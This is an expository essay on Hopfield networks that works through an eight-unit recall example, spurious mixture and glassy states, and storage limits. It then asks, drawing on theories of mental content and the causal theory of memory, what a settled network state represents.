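# What a settled Hopfield state represents: memory retrieval, spurious attractors and self-representation

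## How a Hopfield network settles, and what it is for a state to represent

A Hopfield network is a mathematical model of associative memory, published by the physicist John Hopfield in 1982. Its units each take one of two values and are linked by connections of varying strength. A rule updates the units one at a time until no unit would change. The designer sets the connection strengths so that certain patterns of values are stable, meaning the rule leaves them unchanged. If the network starts from a damaged or incomplete version of one of these patterns, it will usually recover the full pattern.

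People who describe a Hopfield network nearly always say that its final state represents something, such as a memory, a face or a place, but it is less clear which thing it represents. The state might represent the stored pattern, or the damaged input the network started from. A stranger proposal is that it represents itself. It might also represent nothing until a user interprets it. Choosing among these views requires knowing how the network runs and what philosophers mean by representation.

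*Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982) begins with the example of a memory that holds the library reference for a 1941 article by H. A. Kramers and G. H. Wannier. A good memory should produce the whole entry from the fragment "& Wannier, (1941)", and an ideal one would do so even from the misspelling "Vannier". Engineers call such a memory content-addressable, because it finds an entry from part of its content instead of from something like a shelf number. A computer program could get the same result by comparing the fragment with every entry in turn, but *Learning About Learning* (Caprioti, Haas and colleagues, 2026) points out that this search slows down as entries multiply. It may also fail when the input differs from every entry in some systematic way, as when a familiar person has grown a beard. A Hopfield network has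 no list of entries to search, because its patterns exist only as a joint effect of all its connections.

Most of the ideas behind Hopfield's network already existed. Dehghani (2026), in *Memory as an Energy Landscape*, traces the two-valued threshold unit to Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts in 1943 and the link between joint activity and lasting connections to Donald Hebb in 1949, and several researchers had built associative memories by the early 1970s. Hopfield's contribution was to combine these ideas in a network with an energy, a single number that the network's own changes can never increase. This makes it possible to prove that the network comes to rest.

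### Units, weights and overlap

A Hopfield network has N units, and the value of unit i, written s_i, is either +1 or −1. Hopfield's paper used 1 for a neuron that fires and 0 for one that does not, but most later writers prefer +1 and −1 because the algebra is easier. The state of the network at any moment is the vector of its N values. A stored pattern is a vector of the same kind that the designer used to set the connections.

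To store P patterns, the designer gives the connection between units i and j the weight

J_ij = (1/N) × the sum, over all P stored patterns, of (value of unit i in the pattern) × (value of unit j in the pattern).

Each stored pattern adds 1/N to the weight between two units if they have the same sign in that pattern, and subtracts 1/N if they have opposite signs. This is the Hebbian rule, named after Hebb's idea that units that are active together come to support each other. The weight from i to j equals the weight from j to i. No unit connects to itself, so J_ii = 0. Every weight is a sum of contributions from all the patterns, so, as Dehghani remarks, no single weight contains a readable copy of any of them.

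A Hopfield network updates one unit at a time, usually chosen at random. It multiplies the value of each other unit by the weight linking that unit to the chosen one, then adds up the results. The sum is the field on the chosen unit, written h_i. The unit becomes +1 if the field is positive and −1 if it is negative, and keeps its value if the field is exactly zero. The next update uses the values as they now stand. The starting state is the cue. A settled state is one that the rule leaves unchanged, because every unit already has the sign of its field. Mathematicians call it a fixed point, and also an attractor if nearby states flow into it.

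The overlap between the network's state and a stored pattern measures how close the two are. It is the number of units on which they agree minus the number on which they disagree, divided by N. The overlap is 1 when they are identical, 0 when they agree on half their units, and −1 when they are exact opposites.

### A network of eight units

In a small example of the rule, a network of eight units stores three patterns: A = ++++−−−−, B = ++−−++−− and C = +−+−+−+−. Any two of them agree on exactly four units, so their overlap is 0. The cue is A with its first unit flipped, −+++−−−−.

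| Unit | A | B | C | Cue | Field on the unit in the cue state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | + | + | − | 0.625 |
| 2 | + | + | − | + | 0.375 |
| 3 | + | − | + | + | 0.375 |
| 4 | + | − | − | + | 0.875 |
| 5 | − | + | + | − | −0.875 |
| 6 | − | + | − | − | −0.375 |
| 7 | − | − | + | − | −0.375 |
| 8 | − | − | − | − | 0.125 |

The weights follow from the columns for A, B and C. Units 1 and 2 have the same sign in A and in B but opposite signs in C, so the weight between them is (1 + 1 − 1)/8 = 1/8. Units 1 and 8 have opposite signs in all three patterns, so their weight is −3/8. Every weight in the network is ±1/8 or ±3/8.

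The cue agrees with A on seven units and disagrees on one, so its overlap with A is 6/8 = 0.75. With B it agrees on three and disagrees on five, an overlap of −0.25, and the figure for C is the same. The field on unit 1 is the sum of seven terms, one for each of the other units:

1/8 + 1/8 − 1/8 − 1/8 + 1/8 + 1/8 + 3/8 = 5/8 = 0.625.

*Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology* (Yampolskaya and Mehta, 2025) rewrites the update rule in terms of overlaps, which gives a shorter way to calculate the same number. Each stored pattern pushes a unit toward the pattern's value for that unit, with a force equal to the current overlap. Because units have no connection to themselves, the rule also subtracts P/N (here 3/8) times the unit's present value. For unit 1, the push from A outweighs the combined push of B and C, and the total is 0.75 − 0.25 − 0.25 + 0.375 = 0.625, as before.

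Unit 1 has the value −1 and a positive field. When it is updated, it flips to +1, which puts the network in state A. In that state the field on every unit is 0.625 times the unit's value, so each field has the same sign as its unit and the network has settled. The overlap with A has risen from 0.75 to 1, so the network has successfully recalled A.

But unit 8 is also unstable in the cue. Its value is −1 and its field is slightly positive, at 0.125, so it too would flip if it were updated before unit 1. The other six units already match the sign of their fields and would not change. The outcome therefore depends on whether unit 1 or unit 8 is updated first. The network recovers A if unit 1 is first, but ends up in a different state, described in the next section, if unit 8 is.

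Unit 8 is unstable only because the network has no self-connections. *The Hopfield model*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare course notes, shows that leaving them in adds P/N times each unit's own value to its field. In the eight-unit network, that would move the field on unit 8 from 0.125 to −0.25, so the unit would keep its value, while unit 1 would still flip. The network is also heavily loaded. It stores 0.375 patterns per unit, and Dehghani gives about 0.138 as the load at which recall breaks down in very large networks that store random patterns. The three patterns remain stable here because they have zero overlap with one another. At a lower load, the same process can correct a far more damaged cue. In one of Dehghani's simulations, a network of 400 units storing 18 random patterns started from a cue with 28% of one pattern's units flipped, an overlap of 0.44 with that pattern, and finished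 with an overlap of 1.

### Why the network must come to rest

The energy of a state is

E = −½ × the sum of J_ij s_i s_j over all i and j that differ.

The factor ½ corrects for the sum counting every pair twice. The energy is low when units joined by a positive weight have the same sign and units joined by a negative weight have opposite signs.

Now suppose that only unit k flips. The part of the energy that involves unit k is −s_k h_k. The field h_k depends only on the other units, since there is no self-connection, so the flip does not change it. The flip therefore changes this part of the energy from −s_k h_k to +s_k h_k, a difference of 2 s_k h_k. The rule flips a unit only when its value and its field have opposite signs, so s_k h_k is negative and the energy falls by twice the size of the field. If the unit does not flip, the energy stays the same, so no update ever raises the energy.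 Since a network of eight units has only 256 states, and every flip leads to a state of lower energy than any before it, the flips must eventually stop.

The example confirms this. Caprioti and colleagues show that the energy also equals −N/2 times the sum of the squared overlaps, plus a constant P/2. The constant has no effect on the dynamics, and most authors drop it. For the cue, the energy is −4 × (0.5625 + 0.0625 + 0.0625) + 1.5 = −1.25. For A, it is −4 × 1 + 1.5 = −2.5. The difference is 1.25, twice the field of 0.625 on unit 1.

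Dehghani limits the proof to networks that have symmetric weights and update one unit at a time. If all the units in the eight-unit network updated at once, units 1 and 8 would both flip in the first step and flip back in the second, and the network would alternate between the same two states forever. When Hopfield simulated 30 units with random asymmetric weights, most runs still ended in a stable state, but some fell into a short cycle or wandered among a small group of similar states. *Memory and Attractor Dynamics*, a chapter of the textbook *Neuronal Dynamics*, accordingly notes that asymmetric networks can still be described in terms of attractors, but not as moving downhill in energy.

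The proof establishes that the network will reach some settled state, but not that this state will be the intended pattern, or even a stored one. This limit matters most for the question of representation. Many networks also have spurious states, which are settled states that nobody stored. In terms of energy, a stored pattern is simply a low point, and there may be others.

The low place the network reaches depends on where it starts. The basin of a settled state is the set of starting states that end in it. Hopfield estimated how far basins extend by storing five random patterns in 30 units and starting from altered versions of them. When the start differed from the nearest memory in five units or fewer, the network reached that memory more than 90% of the time. When it differed in 12 units, the network reached the memory 20% of the time, about twice the rate expected by chance. Dehghani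 warns against treating basin size as a property of the pattern alone, because it also depends on the update rule and on how one samples the cues. For example, when units update in random order, the eight-unit cue belongs to the basin of A only in the sense that the network can reach A from it.

### Vehicle, content and target

The equations described so far don't determine what a settled state represents. Fields, overlaps and energies are facts about a list of signs, and they would be the same if the units were not neurons. Yampolskaya and Mehta review work that applies the same equations to how cells acquire their types and how molecules assemble themselves into structures.

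Martínez (2025), the *Mental Representation* entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, uses the usual vocabulary for representation. Representations are parts of a system that stand for something, often but not always something outside the system. An everyday mistake, which *Situated Neural Representations* uses to introduce the problem of error, shows how the terms differ. A farmer looks across a field at dusk and mistakes a horse for a cow. The vehicle is the state of the farmer's brain that does the representing, considered as a physical state apart from its meaning. The content is what that state conveys, which is that the animal is a cow. The target is what the state is supposed to be about on this occasion, which is the animal across the field, a horse. The consumer is whatever acts on the state and so gives it a use, here the processes that send the farmer to fetch a milking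 pail. The episode is a misrepresentation because the state's content is false of its target.

Error is possible only because a state's content can differ from its target. If the farmer's state were about whatever produced it, it would be about a horse, and there would be no mistake to explain. Some mental failures are not errors of this kind. If the farmer later tries to recall the horse's name and nothing comes, that is a retrieval failure, but it need not involve representing anything falsely.

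Yampolskaya and Mehta use "target" to mean the stored pattern that the network is most aligned with and ought to converge to. The philosophical sense is wider and leaves open whether the settled state is about that pattern.

Most theorists accept that a theory of representation must allow for error, according to Martínez, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes the distinction between correct and incorrect representation as arguably central to the subject. Theorists disagree about what gives a state its content. On causal theories, a state represents whatever causes it, or whatever would cause it in suitable conditions. On function-based theories, its content depends on the function of the state or of the mechanism that makes or uses it. Proponents usually take a thing's function to be what natural selection or a similar process selected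 it for. On resemblance theories, a state represents the thing whose structure it mirrors, as a street map mirrors the layout of a town.

### Four ways to read one vector

Return to the moment when unit 1 has flipped and the network rests in ++++−−−−. What is that vector about?

Hopfield's paper suggests two answers to the question of what a settled state represents. In one passage, Hopfield writes that the starting point "represents a partial knowledge of the item" and that the system goes on to generate the total information. This suggests that the final state is the complete stored item. On this stored-pattern reading, the settled state represents what the designer stored. Later in the paper, however, Hopfield describes the algorithm as one that "categorizes initial states according to the similarity to memory states". Here the final state seems to classify the input. This is the cue reading,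 on which the settled state represents the current input.

Other texts also move between the two readings. The textbook chapter *Deterministic Hopfield Networks* introduces the procedure as a way to recognise a distorted pattern, which concerns the input, but then requires the network to converge to the correct stored pattern. The review *Place Cells, Grid Cells, Attractors, and Remapping* applies attractor networks to brain cells that respond to an animal's location, and treats settling as a decision about whether the animal is in a familiar place that has changed a little, such as a field under snow, or a new place. This is in effect the cue reading. By contrast, *Redundancy maximization as a principle of associative memory learning in Hopfield networks* describes the end point of recall as a stable state that corresponds to the stored pattern. None of these writers was offering a theory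 of content, and the distinction made no difference for their purposes.

On the self reading, which is less familiar, a settled state represents itself. Someone might argue for this on the grounds that only a settled state stays the same when each unit's value is recomputed from the values of the others. For example, the update rule maps the vector ++++−−−− onto itself.

The remaining view denies that the network supplies any content of its own. Martínez discusses the rings in a tree stump, from which an onlooker can learn the tree's age, although nothing in the tree reads them. Perhaps a settled state is like that. If a librarian uses ++++−−−− as the code for the Kramers and Wannier article, it stands for that article, and if a zoologist uses the same network with the same weights to store descriptions of animals, it stands for an animal. This is hard to reconcile with what Egan, in *How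 to think about mental content*, calls the received view, on which a representational state has its content essentially, so that a state with a different content would be a state of a different type. The vector does not change type when the zoologist takes over the network from the librarian. The other three views concern what the state is about, whereas this one concerns where its content comes from. A user could assign the state a content that concerns the stored pattern, or one that concerns the cue.

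A successful recall does not help us choose between the four readings, because nothing goes wrong on any of them. Let A be the librarian's code for the Kramers and Wannier entry, and let the cue be the pattern produced when a reader types a slightly garbled version of that entry. The network settles into A. On the stored-pattern reading, the state is about the entry the librarian stored, and it gives that entry correctly. On the cue reading, it is about the reference the reader just typed, and it identifies that reference correctly. On the self reading, the state represents ++++−−−− and it is ++++−−−−, so it is correct again, though it is hard to see how it could have been incorrect. If the content is only what users assign, the reader takes the output for the Kramers and Wannier entry, which is the one the reader wanted.

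The cue reading is more sensible if the target is what the cue came from, which here is the reference the reader was trying to type. Unit 1 is −1 in the cue and +1 in the settled state, and on this version the change is an improvement. It would be an error only if the target were the garbled vector itself. But then every repair would count as a mistake, and the most accurate network would be one that left its input alone.

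The settled state depends on the weights, which the designer fixed in advance from the stored patterns, and on the cue, which has just arrived. The readings agree when recall succeeds because the weights and the cue then lead back to the same item. The reader's garbled reference and the librarian's entry are versions of one reference, so a state that is right about either is right about both. No number of successful recalls, in a network of any size, would help decide between the readings, because they would agree every time.

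Inspecting the final vector more closely does not show what it represents. Flipping any one of A's eight units produces a cue that can settle into A, so the final state does not reveal which cue it came from. Its overlap of 1 with the stored pattern does not show that it represents that pattern either, because overlap is symmetric and representation is not. As Martínez notes, if one thing represents another, it does not follow that the second represents the first.

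A case could separate the readings if the cue and the memory led to different things, or if the network settled into a vector that matches no stored pattern. The eight-unit network does the second, with the same weights and cue, if unit 8 updates before unit 1.

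## How settled states arise that were never stored

If unit 8 updates first, it flips to +1, and the eight-unit network moves to −+++−−−+. Units 1 and 8 share a strong negative weight, so the flip changes the field on unit 1 from 0.625 to −0.125. Unit 1, which is at −1, now matches the sign of its field, as does every other unit, so the network settles. This state differs from A at two units and agrees with B and with C at only two units each.

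This state has an energy of −1.5, which is lower than the cue's −1.25, as the proof requires, but higher than A's −2.5. The network cannot move to A because flipping either unit 1 or unit 8 alone would raise the energy by 0.25.

When the units update in random order, the two outcomes are equally likely because only units 1 and 8 are unstable in the cue. Flipping any single unit of A gives the same even chance of reaching A or an unstored state. Self-connections would send all eight of these cues to A, but −+++−−−+ would still be a settled state that other cues reach.

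### A majority of three patterns

The unstored state combines the patterns A, not-B and not-C, where not-B and not-C are the mirror images of B and C, with every sign reversed. Each unit has settled on the sign that at least two of the three share at that unit.

| Unit | A | not-B | not-C | Settled state | Field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | − | − | − | −0.125 |
| 2 | + | − | + | + | 0.125 |
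| 3 | + | + | − | + | 0.125 |
| 4 | + | + | + | + | 1.125 |
| 5 | − | − | − | − | −1.125 |
| 6 | − | − | + | − | −0.125 |
| 7 | − | + | − | − | −0.125 |
| 8 | − | + | + | + | 0.125 |

This is a mixture state, and large networks have them too. A mixture of three random patterns takes their majority sign at every unit. All three patterns agree at about a quarter of the units, and each pattern is in the minority at about another quarter. The mixture therefore agrees with each pattern on about three quarters of the units and disagrees on about one quarter, so its overlap with each is about 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2. In the eight-unit network, the overlap is exactly 1/2 because each of the eight possible combinations of three signs occurs at exactly one unit.

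Without the constant P/2, the energy is −N/2 times the sum of the squared overlaps. A stored pattern has one overlap of 1 and an energy of −N/2. The mixture has three overlaps of 1/2, so its energy is −N/2 × 3/4 = −3N/8. As Dehghani notes, larger squared overlaps lower the energy, and more than one overlap can be nonzero.

Each pattern pushes a unit toward its own value with a force equal to the current overlap, which is 1/2 for all three patterns in the mixture. Where the patterns agree, the pushes add up to 3/2. Where one differs, they add up to 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/2 = 1/2, still in the direction of the majority. The mixture is therefore stable, because every unit already has the sign of its field. The smaller total is weaker than the push in a memory, which is 1 at every unit. In the eight-unit network, the missing self-connections reduce each total by 3/8, leaving the 1.125 and 0.125 in the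 table.

Majorities of five, seven or more patterns behave the same way, with lower overlaps. For five patterns, the overlap with each is 3/8 and the energy is about −0.352N. Gayrard (2025), in *Mixed memories in Hopfield networks*, also constructs mixtures in which the patterns have unequal shares. In one of these, each unit takes the sign of two patterns where they agree, and the majority sign of three other patterns where they disagree. The mixture has an overlap of 1/2 with each of the first two patterns and 1/4 with each of the other three. Gayrard proves that when the stored patterns are few compared with the units, all such mixtures have energies between −N/2 and −N/π, or about −0.318N. They are settled states as long as the number of patterns grows no faster than a constant times N/ln N. Gayrard conjectures that there are no other settled states in this regime. Physicists had known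 about mixtures since the 1980s, but except in the simplest cases the evidence came from simulations and non-rigorous calculations.

As more patterns are stored, mixtures soon outnumber them. Each pattern can enter an equal mixture as itself, as its mirror image or not at all, which makes 3^P combinations for P patterns, and about half of these use an odd number of patterns. Three patterns give 14 such odd combinations: the patterns, their mirror images and eight mixtures. These are all the settled states of the eight-unit network, so more than half of its settled states are mixtures. Ten patterns in a large enough network would give 960 mixtures of three patterns alone. Bruck and Roychowdhury (1990), in *On the number of spurious memories in the Hopfield model*, found that the number of spurious states can grow exponentially even when the stored patterns have zero overlap, so choosing patterns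 that do not resemble one another does not necessarily avoid the problem.

Mixtures are numerous, but a randomly damaged memory rarely leads to one in a large network. Rooke, Krotov and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Thermodynamics of Associative Memory*, point out that such a cue still overlaps substantially with the original memory and hardly at all with any other. The other overlaps are of order 1/√N, or about 0.01 in a network of 10,000 units, and the chance that the cue starts in a mixture's basin approaches zero as the network grows. In the eight-unit network, flipping a single unit shifts the overlaps with B and C by a quarter, so even that small an error can end in a mixture. To settle into a mixture, a large network needs a cue that resembles several patterns at once. Roudi and Treves (2003), in *Disappearance of Spurious States in Analog Associative Memories*, imagine a network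 that has stored a horse and a donkey and then receives a cue resembling a mule. If storage has accidentally created a settled state for the mule, the network will probably get stuck there.

### Why two patterns do not mix

In the standard Hopfield network, an equal blend of just the horse and the donkey would be unstable. Two random patterns disagree on half the units, and the majority rule produces a tie at those units. If the tied units take random signs, the blend has an overlap of 1/2 with each pattern, and the pushes from the two patterns cancel at every tied unit.

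If a few tied units happen to take the horse's values, the overlap with the horse rises to 1/2 + d and the overlap with the donkey falls to 1/2 − d. All the tied units now get a small net push toward the horse, so more of them switch, and the push grows. The energy falls throughout because the sum of the squared overlaps, 1/2 + 2d², grows with d. This continues until d reaches 1/2 and the network is in the horse pattern. *Multitasking network with fast noise* (2013) describes even mixtures as saddle points of the energy, like a mountain pass where the ground falls away on two sides.

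An odd number of patterns can't tie at any unit, because each pattern is either +1 or −1 there. Adding a third pattern to an unstable mixture of two makes the mixture stable by breaking its ties. Where the first two patterns agree, they form the majority, and where they disagree, the third sets the sign.

If ties cause the instability, they should destabilise odd mixtures too. *Associative networks with diluted patterns* (2014) supports this with patterns that contain some blank entries, with value 0. Three patterns can then tie, for example at +1, −1 and 0, and equal mixtures of any number of patterns are unstable when there is little noise. Even a single stored pattern is unstable, because a blank entry is a tie by itself. At other proportions of blank entries and levels of noise, *Multitasking network with fast noise* reports wide regions in which odd mixtures, even mixtures or both are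 stable, so the rule that only odd mixtures are stable is specific to the standard network.

### Noise, load and the limit near 0.138

So far, every unit has always followed its field. Physicists often add noise, measured by a temperature T. A unit with field h then becomes +1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2h/T)). At T = 0 it always follows its field, and at high T it behaves almost at random. When a large network stores only a few patterns, its memories remain stable up to T = 1. Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky calculated in *Spin-glass models of neural networks* (1985) that mixtures become stable only below T = 0.46. Between these two temperatures, the network can still recall its patterns but has no stable mixtures to get stuck in.

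The other stored patterns are a second source of disturbance. Even when their individual overlaps are small, their pushes add up to a random force on each unit, with a typical size of about √(P/N) near a memory. In a second paper, *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985) found that, in the limit of very large networks with random patterns, settled states close to the stored patterns exist up to a load of about 0.138 patterns per unit. Equal mixtures of three patterns are stable only below a load of about 0.03, and mixtures of more patterns need even lower loads. Dehghani's simulation with 18 patterns in 400 units, a load of 0.045, is above the limit for mixtures but well below the limit for memories. The eight-unit network has stable mixtures at a load of 0.375 only because its patterns have zero overlap with one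 another and there is no fourth pattern to add noise.

The limit of 0.138 applies to approximate recall. Just below it, about 1.5% of the units in the settled state differ from the stored pattern, and this fraction drops very quickly as the load decreases. For every unit to be right, the network can hold only about N/(2 ln N) patterns. In a network of 10,000 units, that is about 540 patterns, compared with 1,380 for approximate recall. Between these two figures, the network usually settles in a state that does not exactly match any stored pattern. Physicists still count this state as the memory with a few errors, which seems reasonable when its overlap with one pattern is 0.97 or more and its overlap with the others is close to 0. An exact match is then too strict a test of successful recall.

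The 0.138 limit holds for the Hebbian rule, random patterns with equal numbers of +1 and −1, and noiseless updates, and Dehghani warns against treating it as a constant of associative memory in general. Other rules for setting the weights can store close to N patterns by suitable criteria. Hopfield's simulations in 1982 had suggested a limit of roughly 0.15, three years before the calculation.

### Mirror images and glassy states

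Mirror images, unlike mixtures, arise because the weights contain only products of two values from the same pattern, and reversing both values leaves the product unchanged. If A is settled, its mirror image −−−−++++ is also settled, at the same energy. Amit and colleagues therefore count 2P memory states for P stored patterns. For the same reason, a mixture can include not-B and not-C, although the designer stored B and C rather than their mirror images.

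One cannot tell from the weights whether A or its mirror image, not-A, was stored. Storing not-A instead of A would have produced the same weights, so one has to know what the designer did to identify A as the stored pattern and not-A as a by-product.

A glassy state is a settled state whose overlap with every stored pattern shrinks toward 0 as the network grows, so it doesn't resemble a pattern, a mirror image or a blend of a few patterns. The name comes from spin glasses, magnetic materials in which the atoms freeze into a disordered arrangement. Amit and colleagues call this kind of state truly "spurious" because it contributes nothing to associative memory. As more patterns enter an equal mixture, the mixture's overlap with each falls toward 0 and its energy approaches −N/π, which is also the energy of the glassy states at very low load. Amit and colleagues take this as a sign that mixtures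 of very many patterns merge into the glassy states.

At loads between 0.051 and 0.138, glassy states have lower energy than the memories. The network can still recover a stored pattern from a nearby cue, because a high energy barrier surrounds each memory. Above 0.138, the states close to the stored patterns disappear. The network still settles into one of the many remaining low points in the energy, but the settled state no longer identifies a stored pattern.

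Higher-order networks can also end up in states that resemble no stored pattern. Their energy uses a higher power of the overlap instead of its square, which lets them store many more patterns. According to Rooke and colleagues, these networks have an attractor at zero overlap whenever there is noise. A network started from a badly damaged cue can drift into the region around this attractor, where it keeps changing at random without approaching any memory. The region shrinks to nothing as the noise goes to zero.

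### Averages in modern Hopfield networks

The units of a classical network can only be +1 or −1, so the network cannot rest at the average of several patterns. A majority mixture is the closest it can come. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, introduced a version in which units can take any real value, and there true averages are possible. The update is

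new state = X softmax(β Xᵀx),

where x is the current state, the columns of X are the stored patterns, and β is a positive number chosen by the designer. The update has three steps. First, Xᵀx gives the dot product of the state with each stored pattern, which measures how well they match. Next, the softmax function multiplies each match by β, takes the exponential and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and add up to 1. Finally, the network averages the stored patterns using these numbers as weights. With a large β the best match gets nearly all the weight. With a small β the weight spreads over many patterns. (The same formula describes the attention mechanism in transformers, the networks behind current language models.)

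This network also has an energy, and Ramsauer and colleagues prove that repeated updates bring it to the energy of a stationary point, a state that the update leaves unchanged. They distinguish three kinds of settled state. If one pattern is well separated from the others, a settled state lies close to it, and a single update usually gets very near. If several patterns resemble one another and differ from the rest, a settled state lies near their average. If no pattern stands apart, the only settled state is close to the average of all the patterns.

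The simplest example has one unit and two stored patterns, +1 and −1. The softmax weights are e^(βx) and e^(−βx), each divided by their sum, so the new state is

(e^(βx) − e^(−βx)) / (e^(βx) + e^(−βx)) = tanh(βx).

At β = 0.5, the only value this update leaves unchanged is 0, the average of the two patterns. If the network starts at +1, an exact copy of a stored pattern, successive updates take it to 0.46, 0.23 and 0.11, and it continues toward 0, which was never stored. At β = 2, the update still leaves 0 unchanged, but any small deviation from it grows. A start at 0.1 leads to 0.20, 0.38, 0.64 and 0.85, and finally to about 0.96, while a start at −0.1 leads to about −0.96. The behavior changes at β = 1, where the slope of tanh(βx) at 0 is exactly 1.

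The network never quite reaches +1, even at β = 2, because the pattern −1 keeps a weight of about 0.02. Ramsauer and colleagues therefore count a pattern as stored if all states within some sphere around it converge to a single fixed point inside the sphere, and the spheres of different patterns do not overlap.

A network with two units and three stored patterns can settle into an average over only some of the patterns. For example, if the patterns are (3, 0.5), (3, −0.5) and (−3, 0), the first two are close together and the third is far from both.

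| β | Stable settled states | What they are |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | (1.09, 0) | Near the average of all three, (1, 0) |
| 1 | (3, 0) and (−3, 0) | Average of the similar pair; the third pattern |
| 10 | (3, 0.49), (3, −0.49) and (−3, 0) | One near each pattern |

Every row uses the same stored patterns. At β = 1, the network goes to (3, 0) from either of the two similar patterns. Whether this is a fault depends on what the designer wanted, because (3, 0) also captures what the two patterns share, as a prototype state does.

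### Networks without stable mixtures

Some networks have almost no stable mixtures. Roudi and Treves replaced the two-valued units with threshold-linear ones, whose output is zero up to a threshold and then rises in proportion to the input. This is closer to the firing rate of a real neuron. When the stored patterns had three levels of activity or a continuous range, they found no stable mixtures of two or three patterns. When the patterns had two levels, they found a limited range of conditions in which mixtures of three were stable, and also one for mixtures of two, which are unstable in the standard network.

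In one simulation, Roudi and Treves used 10,000 units and four stored patterns, and started the network from a state that overlapped with three of them. When the patterns had two levels of activity, the network kept all three overlaps at most settings of the gain (the steepness of the units' response), but when they had three levels, it always ended in a single pattern. Roudi and Treves conclude that stable mixtures are "almost a pathological feature" of two-valued coding. They add that this casts doubt on models of schizophrenia that trace disordered speech to spurious states.

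Mixtures of patterns can also be unstable when a network's units are vectors of fixed length that can point in any direction in a space of two or more dimensions. Nicoletti, D'Amico and Negri (2025), in *Statistical mechanics of vector Hopfield network near and above saturation*, found that mixtures in such networks are unstable at every temperature. Any small imbalance between the patterns in an equal mixture grows, as it does between the horse and the donkey. They also cite an earlier result by Amit and colleagues that mixtures become unstable in the standard network if the stored values come from a continuous range instead of being +1 or −1.

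The margins in the three-pattern majority may explain why. With two-valued units and patterns, the weakest push on any unit in the mixture is 1/2. A slight change in the overlaps shifts that to 0.49 or 0.51, which flips no unit, so the mixture survives. Arrows have no such margin, because each one turns a little whenever the overlaps change, and this changes the overlaps further. With continuous patterns, some units have almost no margin because the pushes on them nearly cancel, so a slight change is enough to flip them.

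Without mixtures, the vector networks still have glassy states, which are not stored memories. They also hold fewer patterns. Nicoletti and colleagues put the limit for three-dimensional arrows at about 0.051 patterns per unit, and it falls as the number of dimensions rises.

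## The view that a settled state represents the stored pattern

A network may also settle into unstored states, but its designer meant it to settle into the stored ones, and it can do so because the designer stored them. Removing A's contribution from every weight in the eight-unit network leaves only those of B and C. The field on each unit in state A then becomes −0.25 times the unit's value, so all eight units are unstable. A network that starts in an exact copy of A now leaves it and ends in B, C or one of their mirror images. Many cues lead to A, but none of them helped make A stable, as storing it did.

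De Brigard, in *Simulationism and Memory Traces*, gives an everyday version of the argument. Two friends watch a boat capsize, and the next day only one of them remembers it. Since both saw the same event, the explanation must include something that lasted in one friend and not in the other. Similarly, if two Hopfield networks start from the same cue, update their units in the same order and still settle differently, the difference must lie in their weights, and so in the patterns stored in them.

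Recall is also the network's purpose, since Hopfield wanted a network that returns a whole item from a part of it. If brains contain similar networks, natural selection may have favoured them for the same ability. Every run lowers the energy or leaves it unchanged, whether it ends in A or in a mixture, but lowering the energy is not the purpose. Because the purpose is recall, a settled state can succeed or fail at matching what was stored. The stored-pattern reading therefore allows for error, as a theory of representation must.

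### The vector, the episode and the thing

"The stored pattern" can mean several things. If the librarian entered the code for the Kramers and Wannier article on a Monday, the phrase could refer to the vector ++++−−−−, to the episode in which the librarian entered it, or to the article that the code describes.

The episode of entering the code, the stored vector and the article do not always match. If the librarian misread the year and entered the code for 1914, the network could recall the vector perfectly and still give false information about the article. If the librarian forgot Monday's entry and entered the correct code again on Friday, there would be two episodes but only one vector and one article.

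The vector is the least promising of these as the content of a settled state. If the vector were the content, the state would be about the same list of signs that it consists of, and the stored-pattern reading would be hard to distinguish from the self reading. A defender of the stored-pattern reading does better to say that the state is about the episode or the article.

### The causal theory of memory

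In philosophy, the causal theory of memory explains what links a present memory to a past episode. C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher proposed it in their 1966 paper "Remembering". According to Langland-Hassan's *Propping up the Causal Theory*, the theory begins with three conditions for remembering an event. The person must now represent the event with some accuracy and must have observed it. The observation must also have helped to produce a state in the person that in turn helps to produce the present representation.

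Martin and Deutscher added to the causal condition because an event can cause an accurate representation that is not a memory. In one of their cases, Kent has an accident and describes it to his friend Gray. A second accident wipes out Kent's memory of the first, and Gray tells him about it. Later Kent forgets that conversation and thinks he remembers the accident. His experience caused his present representation only through Gray, so he has relearned the event rather than remembered it. To exclude such cases, the theory requires that the state the experience produced in Kent still exist and help produce his recall.

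In another case, someone is hypnotized at a party and becomes ready to accept any suggestion. If a friend later describes the party in full while this person is still suggestible, the person will represent it accurately because of a state acquired at the party. That is not remembering either, because the same state would have led the person to accept any other story. Martin and Deutscher therefore required the state to be a "structural analogue" of the event, as the groove of a record is an analogue of the music. Robins (2016), in *Representing the past*, argues for a weaker condition, that the state only has to represent the event. Philosophers call such a state a memory trace.

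Both cases have counterparts in a Hopfield network. A technician could copy A onto paper, set every weight to zero and store A again from the paper. The first storage would be a cause of later recalls, but only by way of the paper, as with Kent and Gray. While the weights are at zero, the network is the counterpart of the suggestible, hypnotised guest. Every field is zero, so every unit keeps its value and any cue is already a settled state. If the network starts in A, it stays in A, whether or not anyone ever stored A. The original network would also stay in A, but because its weights hold it there.

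The theory does not require people to know that they are remembering. Martin and Deutscher describe a painter who believes he is inventing a scene but is painting one from his childhood, and they count this as remembering. The theory could therefore apply to a network, which has no beliefs about where its states come from.

### Which job the weights do

In *Engrams as Mental Files*, Andonovski argues that a memory trace both determines which event a person is remembering and carries information about that event. Andonovski compares the trace to a file, which can remain about the same event even when some of its information is wrong or changes. Someone can therefore remember the right party but misremember who was there. Andonovski suggests that a set of cells in the hippocampus may serve as the file's label, pointing to details stored in the cortex.

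The weights of a Hopfield network clearly carry information. In Dehghani's simulation, they supplied the correct values for the 28% of units that were wrong in the cue. It is less clear whether they can determine which event is being recalled. Storing any pattern changes all 28 weights in the eight-unit network, so no weight or group of weights is specific to A.

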